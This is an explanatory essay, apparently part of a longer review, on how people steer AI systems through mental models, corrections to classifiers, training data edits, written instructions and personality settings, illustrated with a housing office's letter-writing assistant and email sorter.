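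Chatbot users can see that they are dealing with a machine, but they have to guess how it works. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that people describe AI systems using analogies and comparisons with human beings, as well as ideas about how the systems work. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), calling a model a companion changes which mental capacities people think it has.

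Some false beliefs about a model can cause harm. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer working with a coding agent, a model that edits files by itself. Programmers use a list called .gitignore to tell their version-control software which files to leave out of the shared code, and those files often contain passwords. A programmer who thinks the agent can't read these files may unknowingly send secrets to another company.

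Professionals who use AI heavily also have theories about how it behaves. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 early adopters to write a brief for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. Their briefs for the colleague explained the goal and let the colleague decide how to reach it. For the AI, they wrote step-by-step instructions with compulsory check-ins, because they expected it to take a request literally and miss its purpose. One participant assumed an AI would "just steamroll right ahead".

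Nobody ran these briefs, so the study doesn't show whether the participants were right. Their view may also be going out of date, since OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec gives its models more guidance on inferring what people want. A user who still writes three pages of rules for a model that no longer needs them wastes her time and may rule out a better approach. Users evidently err in both directions, and the same person may overestimate a model's reliability on simple things while underestimating its ability to understand what she wants.

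### When users answer strategically

Someone who understands a system well may stop giving it honest input. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (Colella, Daee and colleagues, 2020), 21 people helped a program find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. At each step, a participant reported the curve's height at a position chosen by the program. The program used these answers to estimate the whole curve, then chose the position where its estimate plus its uncertainty was greatest. If it was settling on a minor peak, a participant could exaggerate an answer to make it search elsewhere.

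Participants often steered the program by giving distorted answers. Their answers were off by about 20 on average, on a scale where 100 was the largest distortion the screen allowed, and they found higher points in fewer steps than the same program did with honest answers. Only two did worse than the honest baseline. One had misunderstood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what would happen. The screen showed everyone the program's current estimate, and in a small pilot without that display, people steered much less well.

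The false answers did no lasting harm here because each round began with a new curve, but a film service keeps its users' answers. In an example from Colella and colleagues, someone who didn't enjoy the first *Hobbit* film clicks "like" anyway, hoping for more fantasy in the style of Tolkien. A program that takes the click literally wrongly records that she liked the film, and may well recommend the sequels.

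A clerk could be in the same position. If she has learned that the assistant never cuts enough, she might type "two sentences" to get half a page. That works until the assistant stores two-sentence letters as her preference, or an update makes it follow lengths exactly. Her instruction reflects both what she wants and what she believes about the system, so taking it literally goes wrong once that belief is no longer true. Colella and colleagues want systems that anticipate such strategies, but an assistant that treats "two sentences" as an exaggeration will write too much for a clerk who means it. The assistant would be safer asking before it stores a preference.

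### The prediction test

Researchers have studied mental models with methods such as interviews, drawings, card sorting and prediction tests. Sanchez and colleagues point out that each method makes different assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. Asking for predictions suits steering well, since a user has to predict how the model will respond whenever she picks an instruction. A few interviews beforehand are still useful, because they turn up theories that the operator would not have thought to test.

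The operator collects real tasks from the office and writes yes-or-no questions about the drafts, such as "Will this fit on one page?" Each clerk gives a probability before she sees any output, because afterwards she may think she knew the answer all along. The operator then runs the same instruction on, say, 20 letters and counts the drafts for which the answer is yes. To test beliefs about corrections, the operator can use the design of Vafa and colleagues, in which it asks the clerk for a prediction, shows her one correction and the assistant's response to it, and then asks again about a different letter.

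If a clerk predicts a property with probability $p$, and it appears in a fraction $q$ of the drafts, her average squared error is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how wrong her belief is, and it vanishes when she knows the true rate. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how inconsistent the assistant is on that question. It remains even if she knows the rate exactly, unless she can also tell which letters will go wrong. Here are invented scores for one clerk:

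| Belief about | Question | Her prediction, $p$ | True rate, $q$ | Error of belief | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Will a Polish letter get every date right? | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction | After "make this shorter", will the letter fit on one page? | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Instruction | After "make this shorter", will the phone number still be there? | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
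| Correction | After "don't use first names", will the next letter in this conversation comply? | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Correction | Will a letter in a new conversation tomorrow comply? | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

An error that one clerk makes may be her own misunderstanding, but if most of the staff make it in the same direction, the operator should change something, and the scores can help it decide what. The clerk's worst error is thinking that a correction lasts until the next day. The operator could tell her that it doesn't, which should lower her prediction towards 0.05, or add a button marked "apply to all my letters", which would raise the true rate towards her prediction. The button is better if most clerks want their corrections to last.

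An explanation would help less with the phone number. A clerk who learned that the assistant keeps it in only 60% of the shortened letters would still have to check every one, so the operator should have ordinary code put the number back. The assistant is reliable with dates in Polish letters, but the clerk doesn't know it, so telling her its success rate there might be enough. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes this remedy more generally, giving users short statements of how well a system does on particular groups of cases.

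To find out whether a change worked, the operator can give it to half the clerks and test everyone again on new letters. The operator should also check whether the letters improved, because a clerk may correctly predict that the assistant will ignore her instructions. After the next model update, the operator can rerun the same instructions without involving the clerks. If the assistant now follows an instruction more or less often than before, the staff need to be told that what they learned about it is out of date.

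## Steering by correcting examples and training data

A clerk who can't predict what an instruction will do can sometimes show the system what she wants by correcting examples. Suppose the operator of the housing assistant adds a feature that sorts tenants' emails into repairs and arrears folders. When the sorter puts an email about rent in the repairs folder, the clerk moves it to arrears and the sorter learns from the correction. This is called interactive machine learning. A user labels, adds or removes examples, the model updates at once, and the user looks at the result before deciding what to correct next.

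According to *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, Fails and Olsen introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction in 2003 with a program called Crayons. A user painted a few strokes on a photograph to mark, for example, a hand and its background. Crayons used the strokes to train a classifier (a model that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories), which then divided the whole picture into hand and background. The user painted more strokes where the classifier had made mistakes, such as along the edges of the hand.

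Amershi and colleagues describe updates in such systems as rapid, focused and incremental. The model changes immediately after the user's input, only one aspect of it changes, and no single update changes it drastically. By contrast, in one project, biochemists who wanted to group proteins by structure would tell the machine-learning specialists that two proteins didn't belong together, then wait until the next meeting to see a new grouping. With short cycles and small changes, a user can tell which correction had which effect.

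Users also adapt to the system, so Dudley and Kristensson call the process co-adaptive in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*. A professional cellist training a program to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. Students using the same program sometimes changed their goals to suit what it could learn.

People soon tire of only supplying labels. Some systems learn faster by asking people to label the most useful examples, but when a robot did this in a 2010 study, people found its constant questions annoying, and some said they began to "turn their brain off". In 2007, Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email sorter and let them correct it however they liked. Many of the roughly 500 responses went beyond labels, suggesting words the sorter should look for or how much weight to give a word.

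### Correcting the reasons for a decision

Explanatory debugging gives users that kind of control. The system shows which features of an example led to its decision, and the user corrects those features as well as the decision. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built it into an email program called EluciDebug. The program uses naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the evidence together:

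$$\Pr(c \mid d) \propto \Pr(c)\prod_w \Pr(w \mid c)^{f_w}, \qquad \Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{F_{wc}+p_{wc}}{\sum_x (F_{xc}+p_{xc})}$$

Here $\Pr(c)$ is the share of labelled emails in folder $c$, $f_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in the new email $d$, and $F_{wc}$ is the number of times $w$ appears in that folder's labelled emails. The term $p_{wc}$, normally 1, prevents a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the product to zero.

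Suppose the housing office has labelled five emails for each folder, and its sorter looks at four words:

| Word | Count in repairs | Count in arrears | Probability in repairs | Probability in arrears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boiler | 7 | 0 | 8/20 | 1/20 |
| Friday | 8 | 1 | 9/20 | 2/20 |
| payment | 1 | 7 | 2/20 | 8/20 |
| rent | 0 | 8 | 1/20 | 9/20 |

A tenant writes, "Can I make my payment on Friday?" The score for repairs is 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045, and the score for arrears is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040. The folders are the same size, so the sorter gives repairs a 53% probability and files the email in the wrong folder.

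The explanation shows the clerk both words, with colour indicating which folder each word favours and size indicating how strongly. "Friday" favours repairs by 4.5 to 1, and "payment" favours arrears by 4 to 1. She realises that many repair emails mention Friday because the office's plumber visits that day, so she deletes "Friday" from the list. The program refits the model to the remaining three words and now gives arrears a probability of 71%. EluciDebug also marks every other message whose predicted folder has changed, and has an undo button.

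If she had only moved the email to the arrears folder, its probability of belonging there would have risen to 60%. But "Friday" would still have favoured repairs by 3.3 to 1, and might have caused another sorting mistake. She could also have kept the word and changed its weight. Dragging a word's bar up in EluciDebug increases $p_{wc}$, as if the word had appeared in that folder more often.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program on 77 people with little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to teach it to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, starting from ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a classifier puts messages in a category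 where they don't belong or misses ones that do.

People with the full program finished with an average F1 of 0.85 after labelling an average of 47 messages, while the others reached 0.77 after labelling 182. Each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much as the other group's did. They also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, compared with 10.4, though most people in both groups missed that folder size affects the prediction.

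Labelling alone worked better when the researchers later retrained each participant's classifier on every word in the messages that person had labelled. During the session, the labelling-only classifier had used just the ten most informative words. After retraining, the labelling-only group scored 0.94 to the other group's 0.87, because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. Correcting the reasons therefore helps most when examples are scarce. A housing office with thousands of correctly filed emails would do better to train the sorter on those first.

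### Editing the training data

Subject experts can also correct the training data as a whole by removing records or variables they think will mislead the model. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert call this data-centric steering in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025). They recruited 74 healthcare experts, including doctors, nurses and paramedics, some of them still in training. The model predicted type 2 diabetes from female patients' glucose, blood pressure, age and other measurements. The records had many zeros and far more patients without diabetes than with it.

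Half of the experts changed the data by hand. They chose which variables the model would use and set upper and lower limits on each, for example to leave out patients over a certain age. The other half saw a list of problems that the software had detected and chose which automatic repairs to apply. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model repeatedly.

The manual group produced significantly more accurate models, and 84% of its experts improved on the original accuracy, compared with 67% in the automated group. On average, 71% of the changes tried by experts in the manual group raised accuracy, compared with 51% in the automated group. Manual steering took more clicks, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model.

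Trust hardly changed in either group, and neither did people's ratings of how well they understood the system. On an objective test of understanding, the manual group improved significantly and the automated group did not, but the two groups' gains did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.68). With 37 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect on trust. Some manual users worried about damaging medical data, and some became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, having users' colleagues approve changes, and keeping earlier versions so that users can go back.

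The gain in accuracy also needs a check on new patients, because a person who retrains a model several times and keeps the best score may have found settings that happen to suit the data used for scoring. The researchers warn that direct control could lead to such overfitting. If an expert excludes patients over 80 from the training data, the model might also do badly on them, so a hospital should include them in the check.

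Experts need to see the right information before they can choose a useful change. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) compared three dashboards for a similar diabetes model in two studies, one with 70 healthcare experts and another with 30. The first dashboard described the data, showing the distribution of each variable, unusual values and an overall quality score. The second described the model, showing its main decision rules and the variables that most affected its predictions. The third combined the information from the other two.

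People with the combined dashboard improved the model most. They found the task more demanding, but this did not reduce their trust or understanding. Information about the model alone didn't help people much in deciding what to change, which makes sense, since a chart showing that blood pressure matters doesn't show that many of the readings are zero. Information about the data was particularly useful afterwards, for understanding what their changes had done.

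### Corrections that fix one case and break others

The clerk deleted "Friday" while looking at only one email. Another tenant writes, "Is Friday still all right?", about the plumber's visit. The old sorter would have given repairs a probability of 82%, but none of these words are in the new sorter's vocabulary, so its answer is only a guess. If the office gets many emails like this, her correction has made the sorter worse.

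In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) measured how well such decisions work. They asked 25 people with training in machine learning to improve a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each person saw 56 words or phrases, one at a time, and decided whether the model should use each one. The screen showed the F1 score the model would get on 100 reviews with and without it.

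The average score on those 100 reviews, which participants watched on screen, rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews that were not included in the displayed scores, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was not statistically significant, so the participants' work probably had no effect on the model's average performance.

In both this experiment and a separate one with 100 online workers, people's decisions depended about three times as much on how positive or negative a word was in itself as on that score. People couldn't tell from their intuition or the score how the word was used across thousands of reviews.

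Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations of users editing word lists, varying the data, the algorithms and how the simulated users chose their edits. The edits slightly improved the model when it had 500 training examples and slightly worsened it when it had 5,000. This fits the success of EluciDebug, whose users started with ten examples. The simulations covered only choices about words, and the researchers suggest labelling more data may be a better use of people's time.

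The operator can detect this kind of harm by setting aside a few hundred correctly filed emails that the sorter never trains on. After each session of corrections, the operator runs the old and new versions of the sorter on these emails and lists the ones that only the old version filed correctly. The clerk can then see what her change broke and undo it. If she sees the sorter's score on these emails after every correction, she will start making corrections to raise it, so the operator needs a second set that she never sees.

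### Frustrated and distrustful users

Kulesza and colleagues expected that explanations might annoy people who couldn't act on them, since they would see what was wrong but have no way to fix it. Their experiment couldn't test this, because everyone who got explanations could also correct them. It did find frustration among people who had neither. One found the program annoying because he "didn't know what it was basing its predictions off of", and another complained that there was no way to highlight key words.

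An operator could test the idea by giving some clerks explanations they can edit and others the same explanations in read-only form. In ordinary use, a warning sign would be clerks who open an explanation, move the email, and then have to move several more containing the same misleading word. They have found the cause but cannot correct it.

Asking people for corrections may also make them trust a system less. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people 90 pictures in which a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes, with mistakes in 18 pictures. Some participants only said whether the boxes in each picture were right. Others also corrected the boxes, and believed that the program would learn from their corrections between rounds.

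People who made corrections thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less, even when the researchers had arranged for it to improve. The effects were modest, explaining about 4% of the variation in estimates of accuracy and 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remembered the mistakes better because fixing one takes longer than approving a correct answer.

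Their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), provides weaker evidence. It tested the effect of making corrections separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. The experiment had 107 participants, including some whose results came from the 2020 study. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes took a more negative view of how the program had changed over time, but their trust and estimates of its accuracy did not differ significantly from other participants'. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that corrections lowered both.

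In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a classifier guessed whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Some participants rewrote its list of the five most relevant words, and this did not lower their trust. Honeycutt and colleagues argue that relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so people felt they were teaching the system their own view rather than correcting its mistakes. That may be right, but the picture and text tasks differed in many other ways, and no experiment varied subjectivity alone.

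Participants in all groups of the text experiments also thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. A clerk could believe that her corrections are working when they aren't. The operator can check for both errors by regularly asking clerks what share of emails the sorter files correctly and comparing their answers with the true share. If clerks who make corrections give much lower estimates than those who don't, making corrections may be reducing their trust in the sorter. If estimates rise while the true share stays flat, the clerks wrongly believe the sorter is improving.

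### When this suits a language model

All these experiments used real or simulated classifiers. Bhattacharya and colleagues limit their 2025 conclusions to classifiers trained on structured data and say that text may need a different approach. The methods are easiest to apply to a language model when it does a classifier's job, such as sorting emails, because a clerk can say which folder is right and the operator can count the errors.

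They carry over less well to writing letters. A language model has no short list of words and weights that a clerk could edit. It can write an explanation of why a letter came out chatty, but the explanation may not describe what happened inside the network. If she edits that explanation and sends it back, she gives the model a new instruction but doesn't change its parameters.

Putting a few corrected letters into the prompt as examples is the nearest equivalent to interactive machine learning. The effect is immediate, and the clerk can reverse it by removing an example. Examples suit a style that is easier to show than to describe. In Cheng and colleagues' study, they widened the range of formality that two small models could reach.

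The operator can also fine-tune the model by training it further on pairs of original drafts and the clerk's corrected versions. Fine-tuning lacks much of what defines interactive machine learning. Updates are not rapid, because the operator has to collect a batch of corrections first, and they are hard to keep focused, because the same parameters affect many kinds of letter. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a stable habit that staff correct in the same way in hundreds of letters, and the operator needs a way to train the model.

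A clerk's edits also don't record her reasons. If she deletes a paragraph about payment plans because one tenant already has a plan, the model may learn to leave it out for everyone. This is the same mistake as deleting "Friday", but no word list will reveal it. The operator can reduce the risk by asking her whether each edit applies to all similar letters, and training only on those that do. If the arrears team's edits would spoil letters to elderly tenants, each team needs its own version of the model.

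The classifier studies don't show whether fine-tuning on a user's corrections is worth the effort. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, edits did more harm when the model already had plenty of data. That is a reason for caution with a model trained on an enormous body of text, though word lists are only loosely comparable. To find out, the operator can put a few of the same corrections in the original model's prompt as examples and compare its letters with those of the fine-tuned version. The test should use new requests from every team, and staff should judge the letters without knowing which version wrote them. If the prompted model does as well, the operator should use it, because removing a bad example from a prompt takes seconds.

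## Steering with written instructions

Most people steer a language model by adding text to what it reads or taking text away. When a clerk asks the housing assistant for a letter, her request is often the smallest part of that text. The software puts it at the end of a longer sequence:

| Text | Who writes it | Where it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Operator | Every conversation | "One page, unless the clerk asks for another length" |
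| Saved preferences | Clerk, in her settings | All her conversations | "Use plain words" |
| Memory | The assistant, from her earlier conversations | Her later conversations | "Writes mostly to elderly tenants" |
| Conversation so far | Clerk and model | This conversation | Two earlier drafts |
| Current request | Clerk | This letter | "Tell Mr Shah the plumber is coming on Friday" |

Markers show the model where each part begins, but no separate program settles conflicts beforehand. Any word in the sequence can affect the letter, and the model ranks the operator's words above the clerk's only as far as post-training taught it to. Instructions can also interact without contradicting each other. "Use plain words" and the note about elderly tenants may each make the letter longer, although neither mentions length.

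OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* recommends using the system prompt to set tone, level of detail and style across all conversations. OpenAI suggests using memory for recurring facts, such as a user's role, and advises against saving one-off details. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* distinguishes instructions for a whole account from instructions for one project. With a similar feature, the arrears team could keep the stiff style of its letters without imposing it on the colleague who writes to elderly tenants.

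Models can also use saved text in answers where it isn't relevant. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) collects cases in which models mentioned a user's occupation or emotional state in answers to neutral questions. In one case, a user asked what the time value of money is, and the model gave a correct definition but added irrelevant details from her profile.

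### Ready-made personalities

Some products let users adjust tone through settings instead of written instructions. ChatGPT has a default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025 OpenAI added four "characteristics", according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to "More", "Default" or "Less". OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes less warmth as a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness, and gives an example but no measurements.

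According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's personality setting affects how it talks to the user, but the tone of an email it drafts follows the user's instructions and the context. A clerk who selects Professional and still gets chatty letters may wrongly conclude that the model can't write formally. Her custom instructions or saved memories can also override the personality.

In 2026 Anthropic began removing the preset Concise, Explanatory and Formal styles from Claude, according to the company's *Styles are moving to skills*. Styles that users wrote become skills, which are saved instructions that a user calls up with a typed command. The converted skills are off by default, so users who miss the notice may find that their usual style has stopped working. Anthropic suggests that people who don't want skills put the same guidance in their account instructions.

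A personality setting can also change the model for people who never choose it. OpenAI used training as well as written instructions to create a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures, according to its *Where the goblins came from*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. The other third of the mentions appeared in responses that didn't use the setting. OpenAI explained that a habit rewarded under one setting can spread to others, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026.

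### Why instructions are hard to write

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues gave people without AI expertise a prototype tool for designing a chatbot through prompts. The tool supported systematic testing, but participants mostly tried ideas as they came up. They also expected the model to take instructions as a person would, and drew general conclusions from too few attempts.

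*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) described the wider problem and gave it the name that Ziems and colleagues later adopted. In its example, a user types "Write a toast for Taylor" and gets something generic, because she has not mentioned that Taylor is her best friend, is retiring and plays golf, or that the toast should last five minutes and include a joke. To write the better prompt, she has to plan much of the toast before seeing any of it.

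"Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning" divides the difficulty of prompting a model into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to set up a task so that the model can do it. Someone who cuts two pages to one decides what to keep while writing, but a user who delegates the job has to make those choices in advance or leave them to the model. The instruction gap is the difficulty of finding the right words, since a small change in wording can produce a very different text. The intentionality gap is the difficulty of judging the result. A user who went straight from a goal to a finished text has no plan of her own to compare it with, so she can't easily tell whether the model could do better.

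Trying again helps, but people tend to fixate on the first version they see and make small repairs to it. A clerk who starts from a chatty letter may shorten its sentences without considering a different structure. Subramonyam and colleagues base this explanation on cognitive science and an analysis of existing interfaces, and they do not measure how common the difficulty is.

People still reported such trouble in 2026. Ziems and colleagues list the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 12 people who used language models for writing every day. Eleven said they had trouble conveying how much of a quality they wanted. One wanted a text cut to about half its length and got it cut to a fifth.

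The participants in that study were experienced, but the model was Qwen3-8B, which is small by current standards. A stronger model may well need less careful wording, which would narrow the instruction gap. It would narrow the intentionality gap less, because a clerk who hasn't decided what a letter should achieve will still have trouble judging the result. To measure the change, researchers would need to repeat the 2023 study with non-experts and a current frontier model.

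### How post-training can narrow a model's range

A well-written prompt may still fail if the model's habits are too strong. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) study what they call in-context steerability, a model's ability to use new information in a prompt to override its prior expectations. They distinguish this from using a prompt to draw out something the model already knows. For example, a model can learn to translate a sentence from its training, but it needs information about a particular clerk to write in her style.

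Researchers assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many of these tasks, the prompt contains some of one person's answers to a survey, and the model has to predict the next one. For three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers compared the original text predictor with the version its developer had post-trained to follow instructions. In 76 comparisons on these tasks, post-training significantly lowered accuracy 35 times and raised it 7 times. On ordinary tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

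Their results also show that a post-trained model can be wrong about as often as the original but far too sure of its wrong answers. On questions from the World Values Survey, the original version of Google's Gemma 3 chose the person's actual answer 42.1% of the time, and the post-trained version 40.4%. But the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The geometric average of that probability therefore fell from $e^{-1.50}$, or 22%, to $e^{-4.10}$, or under 2%.

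Sorensen and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models strong expectations that examples can't easily override, perhaps because so many training tasks have one right answer. Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the model as it was before post-training. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many valid outputs in random order, such as one person's survey answers. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It can use little besides the description to predict the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. It predicts later outputs best by adjusting to the earlier ones.

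On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, models trained with Spectrum Tuning had a lower loss than the original models in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy improved in only 3, stayed level in 10 and fell in 2. The method therefore mostly preserves flexibility that models lose in ordinary post-training.

These tests don't show that post-training makes models worse at obeying a command such as "be shorter". In Hoscilowicz's experiment, the post-trained Qwen3 responded much more strongly to a short instruction than the version without post-training did. Post-training may strengthen a model's response to explicit commands while making it slower to adapt to examples of an unusual person or style. If giving the assistant five of a clerk's old letters doesn't change its tone, the operator can also try describing what the letters have in common.

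### How much stating preferences is worth

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much people would gain if a system knew their tastes. They used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose between them. They built a statistical model of how people value accuracy, length, tables, links and other features, and how much these preferences vary between people. They estimated, for example, that 46% of users dislike emojis and only 9% prefer shorter answers.

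They then simulated 1,000 users and collected answers from ten language models to 4,916 prompts. The statistical model assigns a value $V$ to each answer for each user. The predicted chance that a user prefers answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}.$$

If A is worth 1 more than B, the chance that A wins is 73%. Averaging these chances over users and prompts gives a predicted win rate, where 50% means no improvement.

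The baseline for each method was always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. A router, which here means a program that chooses among the ten finished answers, beat this baseline 54% of the time when given only the prompt and 65% when also given the user's tastes. Some of that gain came from having ten answers to choose from. Choosing among ten answers from Gemini alone, with the same information about the user, beat the baseline 61% of the time.

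Fradkin and colleagues also tried plain instructions, describing the tastes of each of 100 simulated users in at most four sentences, such as a request for concise answers, and adding them to Gemini's prompt. On 100 prompts, the steered answers won 68% of the time, against 65% for the router that had information about the user. Four sentences did about as well as generating ten answers and picking one. Choosing among steered and unsteered answers from six models won 77% of the time. The instructions suited only the person they described, since the average user would have preferred the steered answer to an unsteered one only 49% of the time.

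All these win rates are predictions, since nobody voted on the steered answers. The researchers took each simulated user's tastes from the statistical model, wrote instructions to match, and used the same tastes to score the results. This tests whether Gemini follows clear requests for features that the statistical model counts. It largely bypasses the gulf of envisioning, because it doesn't test whether a clerk could work out her own tastes and put them into words.

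The results depend heavily on how links are scored. Links accounted for 42% of the gain from steering, but the statistical model gives credit for a link whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, steering would win 61% of the time and the router 64%. The votes also don't show whether a person always likes tables or just wanted one that day, and a saved preference is useful only in the first case. Fradkin and colleagues put less weight on the exact figures than on the method, because newer models have overtaken the ones they tested.

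### Instructions that fade

An instruction that works on the first letter may have less effect on the twentieth. Suppose the system prompt has 200 words, and each request and draft together add 400. The system prompt makes up a third of the text after one letter but only about 2% after twenty. The earlier drafts also act as examples, so a single chatty letter gives the model a chatty style to imitate. The models that were asked to play a struggling student had a similar problem when they drifted back to articulate answers.

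The software may also shorten or drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long for the model to read. A correction the clerk typed in the morning could then disappear by the afternoon. She may not notice, because her preferences are scattered over dozens of messages.

The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each letter. If clerks need to keep earlier drafts in view, the software can repeat the instruction just before each request. Corrections that should last belong in saved preferences or the system prompt. Instructions will lose their effect at different rates in different models, so the operator should test the model it uses.

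### Turning written preferences into controls

Zhang and colleagues tried to make degree easier to specify with an interface called Malleable Prompting. A user writes an ordinary prompt, selects a phrase such as "formal", and turns it into a slider. Other phrases become on-off switches, menus or counters. For example, "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter with buttons to raise or lower the number.

Menus and counters simply replace words in the prompt. The slider changes how the model chooses each word. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the next word is $x$ without the phrase "formal" in the prompt, and $p_a(x)$ the probability with it. For a slider setting $\lambda$, the software calculates

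$$\log p_\lambda(x) = \log p_0(x) + \lambda\,[\log p_a(x) - \log p_0(x)]$$

and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. At 0 the phrase has no effect, at 1 it has its usual effect, and the slider goes up to 3. Suppose "formal" raises the probability of "regret" from 1% to 2% and lowers that of "Hi" from 4% to 2%. At a setting of 3, "regret" rises to 1% × 2³ = 8% and "Hi" falls to 4% × (½)³ = 0.5%, before rescaling.

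Zhang and colleagues compared their method with writing a number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". Ideally, moving up one step on the seven-point scale would make the text one point more formal. Across the qualities they tested, their method produced an average change of 0.61 points per step, compared with 0.32 for written numbers. Another language model scored the texts, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

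The 12 participants also tried to reproduce target texts with the interface and with an ordinary chat. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of the 4 target preferences with the interface and 3.31 with the chat. The difference was much larger when participants rated how well they could get closer to the desired text, with averages of 6.42 out of 7 for the interface and 3.58 for the chat. Feeling in control is therefore a poor measure of how much the interface improved the texts. The interface also suggested preferences, highlighted the words that each control had affected and kept a map of earlier drafts, so the sliders may not account for all of the improvement.

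Eight participants preferred ordinary prompts for simple, well-defined tasks. For example, a clerk who wants a one-page letter can ask for one. A slider would be more useful for adjusting formality, but the operator can add this kind of slider only with access to the model's word probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide in full.

### Writing and testing a standing instruction

The operator should begin with real requests. It might collect 80 from the housing office, covering every team, and set half aside for a final test. Staff then agree on what a good letter contains. Code can check a letter's length and whether it includes the appeal deadline and phone number. Staff have to read the letters to judge their formality.

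"Be brief and formal" leaves most of these decisions to the model. A fuller instruction might read:

> Keep letters to one page, about 250 words, unless the clerk asks for another length. Begin with "Dear" and the tenant's title and surname. Leave out small talk. Tenants often show these letters to an adviser, so give the decision and the reason for it in the first paragraph. Always include the office's phone number, any sum owed and any appeal deadline, even if the letter then runs over a page.

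The text replaces the word "formal" with features a reader can check, gives the reason for an unusual requirement, and specifies what to do when brevity conflicts with completeness.

To see whether a change in ChatGPT's settings has worked, the technology writer Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, suggests running the same prompt once before and once after. That is a sensible start, but one pair of answers can mislead. When Fradkin and colleagues had models answer the same prompts five times, the value of a model's answers varied about as much from one attempt to the next as its advantage over other models varied from prompt to prompt. The operator should therefore run each version of the instruction several times on every request. With 40 requests and three runs of each, invented results might look like this:

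| Version | Fits on one page | Keeps all required details | Formal enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15% | 98% | 30% |
| "Be brief and formal" | 85% | 70% | 80% |
| Full instruction | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Full instruction, after 20 other letters in the same conversation | 70% | 97% | 65% |

With the short instruction, the model corrects the length and tone but drops details from nearly a third of the letters. Someone who checked only what the clerks had asked for would have missed these omissions, and requests to rewrite a text often have side effects like this. The last row shows that the instruction has less effect as the conversation gets longer, so the operator should start a new conversation for each letter.

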